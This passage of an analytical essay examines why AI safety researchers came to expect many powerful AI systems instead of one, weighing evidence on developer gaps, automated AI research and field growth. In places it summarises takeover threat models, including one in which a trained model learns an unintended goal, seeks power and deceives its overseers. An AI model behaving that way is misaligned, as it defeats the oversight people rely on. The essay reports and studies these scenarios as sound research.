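The figure also depends on how the team interpreted the first part of Christiano's "What failure looks like". His later comments suggested that he had imagined some power-seeking in it, but the team analysed a version without any, partly to keep it distinct from the other threat models. If they had included power-seeking, the story would probably have joined the larger group, leaving only Critch's in the smaller one.

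The team then asked its members which threat model they considered most likely if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. They agreed on one in which a developer scales up a model much like existing ones and trains it with human feedback. The model learns an unintended goal, seeks power and deceives its overseers. Cotra's was the closest published account. So DeepMind's researchers, like Christiano in 2016, expected many systems but attributed the danger to how a developer trains a single system.

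They acknowledged that they hadn't analysed interacting systems much. Training can give an AI good feedback and still leave it with a goal that goes wrong in unfamiliar situations. They noted that none of the threat models they reviewed described a group of systems whose interactions become disastrous for this reason.

The ten threat models aren't a random sample of the field's writing. The team focused on the most popular accounts in which the main cause is technical, and left out those in which people make bad decisions about how to use AI. That choice probably excluded some stories about rivalry between companies or states.

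### What researchers published

In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues looked for clusters in the alignment literature and found five. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists them as agents trained to act in an environment, theoretical foundations, tools such as language models, governance, and human values. None of the five is defined by interactions between AI systems.

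This suggests that multi-agent work was not yet a large and separate body of writing, but it doesn't show that there was none. Clustering groups texts by what they have most in common, so a topic scattered among several clusters can go unnoticed. The number of agents in a paper can also mislead, because not every agent is an AI. The cluster on agents includes two-player "assistance games", in which a single AI works with a person and has to learn what that person wants.

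The best figures for recent work come from the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in an annual series from the research group Arb. Its editors went through a year of papers and forum posts and sorted about 800 links by research agenda. One of them added a new heading, "Multi-agent first", because he had noticed a large trend towards treating interaction between agents as the main problem. The heading covers six agendas with 62 outputs between them, but some are much closer to this subject than others:

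| What counts as multi-agent work | Outputs | Share of about 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All six agendas | 62 | 8 percent |
| Aligning several AIs, plus aligning institutions, economies and other processes | 37 | 5 percent |
| Only theory and tools for aligning several AIs | 24 | 3 percent |

The largest count includes research on whose values an AI should follow when communities disagree, a problem that involves many people but can arise with only one AI. The middle count adds an agenda close to the "ecosystem alignment" that Kulveit and colleagues called for, although that agenda also covers conflicting drives inside a single system. The review lists about 200 outputs on interpretability, more than three times as many as under the whole multi-agent heading.

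Eighteen outputs in other sections of the review also involve several AIs. They cover weaker models that train stronger ones, AIs that supervise other AIs as they improve, and AIs that debate each other in front of a judge. Most of this work uses the extra systems to get one trustworthy result, much as iterated amplification does. Adding these outputs to the narrowest count would raise it from 24 to 42, but the increase would not be evidence of more interest in how independent systems bargain or compete.

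Output counts are also a poor measure of effort. The review loosely estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models during and after their main training, but it lists only 18 outputs for that work. By outputs alone, multi-agent research would look more than three times as large as this work. The review also excludes policy, strategy and indirect risks, which cover much of the writing about rival companies and states.

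The data contain some errors. The editors spent about two hours on each entry and say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects. One reader reported that three outputs listed for his organisation had the right links but invented titles, and that a critique listed beside them didn't seem to exist. He suspected that a language model had produced them. A few such mistakes would hardly change a share of 8 percent, but they are a good reason not to treat the difference between 24 outputs and 26 as meaningful.

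The new heading makes it hard to measure growth. If one edition lists a paper on bargaining under theory and the next lists similar papers under "Multi-agent first", the multi-agent total will rise even if researchers write no more such papers. A fair comparison would sort the outputs of all three editions, and ideally those of 2016, under the same headings. Without that comparison, the 2025 figures show how much multi-agent work there was, but not how fast it grew.

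Guidance for companies that build and deploy AI agents shows a similar balance. A companion report in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is "Multi-Agent Stability", but most of the others, such as limiting what an agent can access and making sure people can interrupt it, would apply even if a company ran only one agent.

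## Whether evidence about AI drove the change

Forecasts may have changed because researchers learned something new about AI. If so, the evidence should have come out before the texts that assumed many systems, and those texts should have cited it. Researchers should also have moved back towards expecting one dominant system whenever new evidence pointed that way.

### What came first

Evidence from the history of technology is one candidate for what drove the change. AI Impacts collected examples of sudden technological jumps from 2015 or earlier until at least 2019, according to its *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019). Its founder, Grace, reported the main results in *Discontinuous progress in history* in April 2020.

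The scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020 are another candidate. The researchers found that a language model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as developers train it with more computing power, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase. A developer could therefore estimate how well a larger model would predict text before training it.

The scaling laws support Christiano's expectation of gradual progress, but they don't imply any particular number of developers. Once the method is public, any company with enough money can use it, which narrows the gap between rivals. But if each step costs ten times as much as the last, few companies can afford to keep up.

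The last candidate is the close competition among AI companies, which became visible only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The table sets this evidence beside the main early texts that assumed many systems:

| Date | Evidence | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Historical cases accumulate | |
| November 2016 | | Christiano on prosaic AI alignment |
| February 2018 | | Takeoff speeds |
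| January 2019 | | Reframing Superintelligence |
| March 2019 | | What failure looks like |
| January 2020 | Scaling laws | |
| April 2020 | Results of the historical study | |
| June 2020 | | ARCHES |
| December 2020 | | Open Problems in Cooperative AI |
| March 2021 | | Critch's production web |
| February 2024 | A rival overtakes GPT-4 | |

Christiano and Drexler set out their main arguments before the scaling laws appeared, and all these texts came out nearly three years before anyone overtook GPT-4. Most respondents to the August 2020 survey had already lowered their estimates for the single-AI scenario. So close competition between companies can't have started the change, though it may have kept it going.

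### What the early texts relied on

Christiano's 2018 economic argument for expecting close rivals didn't depend on any recent result in AI. Critch and Krueger cited the Montreal Protocol and the 2010 flash crash. Dafoe and colleagues relied on game theory and the history of cooperation. Critch based his production web scenario on earlier writers' ideas about automated companies.

Two of the texts did draw on experience with AI. Christiano's 2016 essay cited the long success of learning algorithms, and Drexler's report cited programs that were already searching for better network designs. Both observations make it more plausible that powerful AI will come from a large industry, and less plausible that it will come from a small team finding one missing insight.

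This suggests a better version of the evidence explanation. The success of machine learning came early enough to influence all the texts in the table, and it changed how researchers imagined AI being built. But it didn't lead them all to the same conclusion about how many powerful systems to expect. Yudkowsky and Soares took AlphaGo, one of the field's most famous successes, as a reason to expect a single winner. Researchers can also be influenced by evidence they never cite, so missing citations weaken the explanation without ruling it out.

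### Jumps in the history of technology

Grace examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each pushed some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. For example, the best explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, over about a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons had around 4,500 times the power of TNT.

She concluded that such jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump. But people had suggested many of these trends because they suspected a jump, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. The two AI trends in the study looked fairly smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the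 deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Some of the jumps came from gradual progress. Aeroplanes got faster and flew farther year by year, but they couldn't compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one managed it in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the record-holding liner. This supports Yudkowsky's point that smooth improvement in a technology can still have sudden effects.

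The study also shows why a jump need not leave one power ahead. The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1957, cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. But the United States began launching its own Atlas missile the same year.

Grace's results should have made researchers slightly more open to a sudden takeoff if they were following this evidence closely. But researchers kept writing about many powerful systems, and none of the main texts treated her results as a setback. This is a weak test because the results changed her own view only modestly and concerned the speed of takeoff more than the number of competitors.

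### How close the leading developers are

Better evidence on the number of competitors came later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

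Counting those changes of model makes the contest look more open than it was, because a company's new model often replaced its own earlier one at the top. In a later edition of Epoch AI's index, which gives the developer of each record-setting model, only nine of the 17 changes passed the lead from one company to another, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ever held it. OpenAI had the top model for about 80 percent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including three unbroken stretches of roughly six to seven months.

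On the other hand, the margins were often tiny. In the later edition, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is less than a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, whereas in the earlier one GPT-5.5 Pro is slightly ahead. Both differences are well within the index's margin of error. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored about five points below the record. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Moonshot was four to five months behind.

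Epoch AI also compared the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Between January and May 2026, the open models were about four months behind on average. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up unless the data clearly show that it is worse. If it must score higher to count, the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't practise for.

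National leads have lasted longer. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The earlier formula for a lead, 2^(L/d), turns these delays into differences in ability. A common measure of AI's ability is the length of task it can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that this length doubles about every four months, which gives:

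| Delay | Length | Leader's advantage in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Median time before a newer model takes the lead | 7 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Best open models behind closed ones | 4 months | 2 times |
| The same, on the stricter test | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Chinese models behind American ones, on average | 7 months | 3.4 times |

The table shows that the leading systems were close by one technical measure, but not that they could hold each other in check, because task length doesn't measure power. An AI that can work alone for two days instead of one doesn't give its owner twice the army or twice the income. The extra day might make no difference to a rival, or it might be enough to find a flaw in the rival's defences.

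The economist Brad DeLong drew a stronger conclusion in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*. He reasoned that if the top model's lead over the rest had shrunk from 26 to 6 percent on Epoch's index, the AI market was no longer "winner-take-all". These percentages mean little because the index has an arbitrary zero point. Adding 100 to every score would lower the percentages without changing the gaps. DeLong may still be right that similar products will compete on price, but cheap and similar products today don't rule out a decisive lead later.

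### Evidence for a widening lead

Public scores also leave out models that companies don't release. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and it warns that leading companies don't always release their best ones. Its data include an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but give it no score. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face that July were also copies of a model OpenAI didn't intend to release. Because several companies hold models back, the gap between their best private systems could be larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones.

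A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, which brings back the original argument about self-improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in detail in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. It rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

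OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Whether this speeds up progress depends partly on r, a measure of how much improvements in AI make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed that high after full automation,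 and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

At that pace, task length would double about every 12 days. If the delay stayed the same, a rival four months behind would trail by ten doublings, or about a thousandfold, compared with a factor of two now. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. They also say that the spread of technology, which would shorten the delay in the formula, could help preserve checks on power.

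Their estimates are uncertain, and experiments may need more computing than companies can supply. They also describe what would follow full automation, which hasn't happened. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing from outside. Their condition, with the best available figures, is roughly

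1 × x × 6.5 > 1, which means x > 0.15

Here x is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point on Epoch's index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The 1 comes from past data, in which algorithms improved about as fast as research effort grew. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI researchers at least 15 percent more productive.

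To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point, while reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

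They call the calculation rough, and they expect the return per point to be rising, so the loop may yet become self-sustaining. It might speed up only narrow abilities that are easy to test, such as coding and mathematics. But if it takes hold more broadly, they expect that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power. The case for a single winner requires this feedback, which by September 2026 was growing but apparently still too weak.

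### Whether anyone changed their mind

GPT-4's lead gives a rough test of whether forecasts depend on how far ahead the leading developer is. From March 2023 to February 2024 no other model scored higher, which should have made a single winner seem more likely. Yet in 2023 Hendrycks argued that it was more reasonable to expect many competing systems. The best-known recent forecasts of one dominant power came out after GPT-4 had lost its lead. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, less than four months after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and *AI 2027* followed in April 2025.

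Three texts can't represent a whole field, but their dates don't fit well with the idea that close competition led researchers to expect many powerful systems. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* relied on different evidence. They expected AI to automate AI research, so in their view a small gap between developers didn't rule out a single dominant power.

Some researchers have clearly revised their views after seeing new evidence. Grace came to think sudden jumps were more common than she had thought. Drexler conceded in 2023 that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, which moved him partway back towards the systems his report had argued against. But Kokotajlo's best-documented reversal came from finding a mistake in his own reasoning rather than from a new fact about AI.

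The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, cites the group's November 2026 update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

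These revisions concern when AI will automate research and how fast progress will then be, not how many powerful systems there will be. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the scenario's authors, covers takeoff and "Will there just be one AGI?" as separate topics. Researchers have often said that evidence changed their view of takeoff or of what AI can do. It is much harder to find one who says that a measured gap between developers changed the number of powerful systems they expect.

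## Whether new people in the field drove the change

A field's average view can change even if none of its members changes their mind. If safety researchers as a group came to doubt that one AI would dominate, there are four ways it could have happened:

- **Arrival:** newcomers bring a different view with them.
- **Persuasion:** existing members change their minds.
- **Departure:** people who hold the older view leave.
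- **A redrawn boundary:** people who always held the newer view start to count as members.

A reader of Adamczewski's 2019 account proposed that the field's boundary had moved. The reader said there were surely people in 2010 who thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that by 2019 they were "inside the fence more than before". A change in the boundary, like people joining or leaving the field, is a composition effect, meaning that the average view changes because the membership does.

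### Dividing the change into two parts

Suppose we divide the field into groups and know, at two dates, each group's share of the field and the percentage of its members who expect many powerful systems. The change in the field's average is then

total change = Σ (average share × change in view) + Σ (average view × change in share)

where Σ means adding up over all the groups, and each average is the midpoint between the two dates. The first sum is the part due to groups changing their views, and the second is the part due to composition.

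In this invented example, old hands shrink from most of the field to a minority:

| | Share of the field | Expect many systems | Part due to views | Part due to composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hands | 80% to 30% | 10% to 20% | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 | 15 × −0.5 = −7.5 |
| Newcomers | 20% to 70% | 60% throughout | 0 | 60 × 0.5 = 30 |
| Whole field | | 20% to 48% | 5.5 | 22.5 |

Support rises by 28 points, of which 22.5 come from changes in who works in the field and 5.5 from longtime researchers changing their views. This split uses the midpoints between starting and final values as a compromise. Longtime researchers' change of view would account for 8 points if we used their starting share of the field, and 3 if we used their final share.

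Even the 5.5 points might not come from persuasion. If the field starts with 100 people, 80 are old hands, and 8 of those expect many systems. If 40 of the other 72 leave, the 8 make up 20 percent of the 40 old hands who remain, although nobody has changed their mind. Those 40 are 30 percent of the field if it has grown to about 133 people. Distinguishing persuasion from departure requires tracking individuals, including those who left.

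The calculation also doesn't explain why newcomers hold their views. It would count a student who joined the field after reading about close competition between AI companies as a new arrival, even though evidence about AI had formed the student's view. Burden and colleagues say in their history that both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning drew researchers and money into the field. So new evidence and new people are not always competing explanations.

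### How many people joined

Nobody has measured these views for old hands and newcomers separately, but there are rough counts of how many people work in the field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 count, collected earlier guesses of about 30 full-time technical safety researchers in 2017, 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Its own total for 2022 was 277, with a range from 99 to 558. A follow-up, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), found 604. Both counts come from lists of organisations, which can be grouped roughly by type of employer:

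| Employer of technical researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 55 | 90 |
| University groups | 68 | 131 |
| Government bodies | 0 | 51 |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and others | 74 | 332 |
| Independent researchers and students | 80 | not listed separately |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

If there were 50 technical researchers in 2020 and all of them stayed, they would make up about 8 percent of the 2025 total. Even if all of them had switched from expecting one dominant system to expecting many, the share of the field expecting many in 2025 would have risen by only about 8 percentage points. About four-fifths of the people in the 2025 count work at organisations founded in 2020 or later. Some of these organisations employ veterans (Christiano, for example, went to the Alignment Research Center), but most of their staff must be newer.

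The field's growth came too late to have started the change. When Christiano and Drexler published their main arguments, the field had a few dozen technical researchers. Most respondents to the August 2020 survey said they had already lowered their own estimates for the single-AI scenario, which suggests that they had been persuaded. Newcomers could have changed the field's average estimate much more after 2020, but no comparable survey recorded what they believed.

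The early counts are also shaky. The 2025 analysis assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 thought the resulting total of about 50 for that year was too high, and the analyst agreed. The reader guessed 30 at most. Another reader noticed that each new edition raised the figures for past years, partly because it added people who had been doing the work all along. This reader suspected the 2025 total was still too low by a third to a half. Commenters also thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were small.

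### Where the boundary moved

Non-technical work, such as governance, policy and advocacy, grew faster. Rounded estimates put it at 100 people in 2022 and 500 in 2025, which would raise its share of the field from a quarter to almost half. Burden and colleagues say that governance brought in political and social scientists, partly because more people recognised that a catastrophe might not come from a purely technical mistake. People who study states and companies usually start by considering several actors, so their arrival could have changed the field's average assumption considerably. But many of them may still expect one state or company to win, as Aschenbrenner did.

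Part of this growth comes from a change in which organisations were counted. The 2025 list includes ten non-technical organisations that existed in 2021 but are missing from the 2022 list. Together they have 107 staff, more than a fifth of the 2025 total. Two of the ten, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, are best known for work on the present-day effects of AI on society. One commenter thought even the 2022 list was too broad, arguing that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology didn't focus on AI safety and that the true non-technical total was about 55.

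The disagreement comes partly from how people define "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this doesn't fit how people in the field talk, because those people often describe its purpose as preventing catastrophes from future systems. An engineer who works out how self-driving cars from rival companies should merge into one lane is a safety researcher on the simple view, but probably not on the narrower one. If the field adopts the simple view, it gains a member who has always worked on many systems, even though her work hasn't changed.

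Some outside critics may be in the same position. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society. Their view partly resembles the concern about institutions in "Gradual Disempowerment". Any measured average would depend on whether such people were counted as sceptics outside the field or as members with a different view of the danger.

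The lists show less change for technical work on many systems. In 2022 they included three people at Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, two at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague and two at Critch's company, Encultured AI, who together made up 2.5 percent of technical researchers. In 2025 the laboratory had eight, the Prague group five and a new start-up called Softmax three, for a total of 2.6 percent. These specialist groups more than doubled, but the field grew about as fast. The numbers are too small and too rough to rule out a modest rise in their share, and they leave out people at larger organisations who study interacting systems.

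### What happened to the older view

MIRI is the clearest case of departure. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists its technical research as ending in 2024 and its advocacy work as a separate entry from that year. MIRI's leaders still hold the older view that one AI will dominate, so they left the count of technical researchers without changing their minds. Their departure had little effect on the field's average view by then, because MIRI's ten researchers were under 4 percent of the technical total in 2022.

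A survey can also miss people who are still in the field. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts how human-level AI might turn out. Many held what the interviewer called traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more opposed such views than the interviewer had expected. The interviewer approached some members of MIRI, but none was available. *Big Picture AI Safety* acknowledges this as a serious gap, since many respondents criticised MIRI and nobody from MIRI was interviewed to respond. With only 17 interviewees, adding two or three MIRI staff could have made the field look noticeably more traditional.

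### Who paid, and what recruits read

Who enters the field depends on who interests people in the subject and, usually, on who pays them. By September 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety research, according to Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They object that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have too much influence over which dangers get attention. The Cooperative AI Foundation's initial $15 million, from a different funder, is less than 5 percent of Open Philanthropy's total, though the two sums cover different periods and purposes.

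A grant can bring researchers who already study interacting systems into the field, or it can give researchers who don't study them a reason to start. The second effect could increase the number of multi-agent papers without changing researchers' forecasts.

Scholars of science and technology have also studied how the field recruits. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and then takes a job building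 language models. It also describes how the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived grant-maker funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, helped this community expand in 2022.

A recruit like this student would probably meet the argument for one dominant AI before any of the alternatives. This is a problem for a simple arrival explanation, in which newcomers automatically favour many systems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers worried about existential risk building their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Newcomers who learned the subject there may have started out with older views than those who came from multi-agent research or political science. Any calculation of newcomers' effect should therefore group them by where they came from.

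### Tracing individual careers

Critch's career shows how hard it can be to classify even one researcher as new or established. He has a doctorate in mathematics, worked as a trader at Jane Street and was a research fellow at MIRI, the institution most closely associated with the single-AI forecast, before he joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He was therefore not new to the field when he published ARCHES in 2020.

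In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch predicted a "massively multipolar" economy in which individually aligned systems could still do great harm together. He compared this to a patient getting a huge bill because nobody cleared a medical appointment with the insurer. The patient, the doctor's office and the insurance company could each have checked, none of them wanted this outcome, and nobody in particular is at fault. He expected companies to neglect such failures because no single company has to answer for them.

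These are arguments about incentives and institutions, and he doesn't say in the interview that he used to expect a single winner. He may have changed his mind at MIRI or after leaving, or he may have disagreed with his colleagues all along. Some of his ideas came from outside alignment research, which shows that outside ideas can enter the field without new people joining it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert gave him interdisciplinary advice for *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and he connected his agent-agnostic processes with the sociological idea of a "field", a setting whose structure explains how people in it behave. He also cited work that drew on Charles Perrow's 1984 book about accidents in tightly connected systems.

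"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" is a much clearer case of new people entering the field, since most of its authors came from multi-agent research. Seven of the eight were affiliated with DeepMind, and they thanked the company's Multi-Agent team. Dafoe and colleagues traced their subject back to computer simulations of the 1970s and 1980s, and cited a 1997 argument for studying agents whose interests partly conflict. These researchers already worked on systems with several agents, so they didn't have to give up a belief in one dominant AI to write about them.

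They also didn't present the work as a branch of safety. Dafoe and colleagues wanted cooperation added to a list of worthwhile aims for AI research that already included safety, fairness and interpretability, and they warned against letting the new field blur into "aligned AI". They rejected the name "multi-agent AI" because it didn't describe the purpose of the research. Five years later, three of them (Hughes, Leibo and Larson) co-wrote "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", which is about safety. Whether they joined the safety field or the field expanded to include them is partly a question of wording. Either way, the 2022 and 2025 headcounts would probably have missed them at DeepMind, because the analyst counted only its safety and interpretability teams.

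The other prominent figures fit no single pattern:

- Christiano was already questioning the single-winner forecast in 2014, so he didn't need persuading later.
- Drexler's services model resembles his earlier work on nanotechnology, so he seems to have brought the view with him, though he later gave some ground to general agents.
- Ngo, a newcomer in 2019, thought a general system was a likelier route to superintelligence than Drexler's services.
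- Kulveit leads the Prague group on complex systems, which was in the 2022 headcount. His interest in interacting systems therefore came well before "Gradual Disempowerment", though this doesn't tell us what he believed when he entered the field.

Most of the best-known writers on many systems seem to have had the idea early or brought it from outside the field, though Ngo's example shows that newcomers could also resist it. The 2020 survey suggests that many less prominent researchers changed their minds. Both can be true if a few early dissenters and outsiders wrote the arguments and others in the field found them convincing. But a handful of famous careers is a poor sample, because people become known for many-system work by defending it, and researchers who quietly moved the other way left little record of the change.

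### What a real calculation would require

To fill in the formula, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question at two dates several years apart, record when each person joined and from which field, and find the people who had left. They should tell respondents what to count, such as independent sets of goals, and ask about forecasts separately from research topics. To measure how much the field's boundary affects the result, they could calculate it twice, once with the membership rules of the first date and once with those of the second.

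A small survey wouldn't be enough. With 75 replies at each date, as in 2020, and different people each time, chance alone could move the measured change by about 14 points in either direction. That is more than the 5.5 points contributed in the invented example by people already in the field changing their views. Surveying the same people both times would reduce this error, because each person's two answers could be compared.

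Researchers could partly answer this question now using published papers. They could look up the earlier publications of everyone who wrote about interacting AI systems in 2025 and count how many had worked on single-system alignment, how many came from multi-agent research and how many were new to AI. This would distinguish newcomers to the field from researchers who switched from single-system alignment, though only in technical work and not in forecasts.
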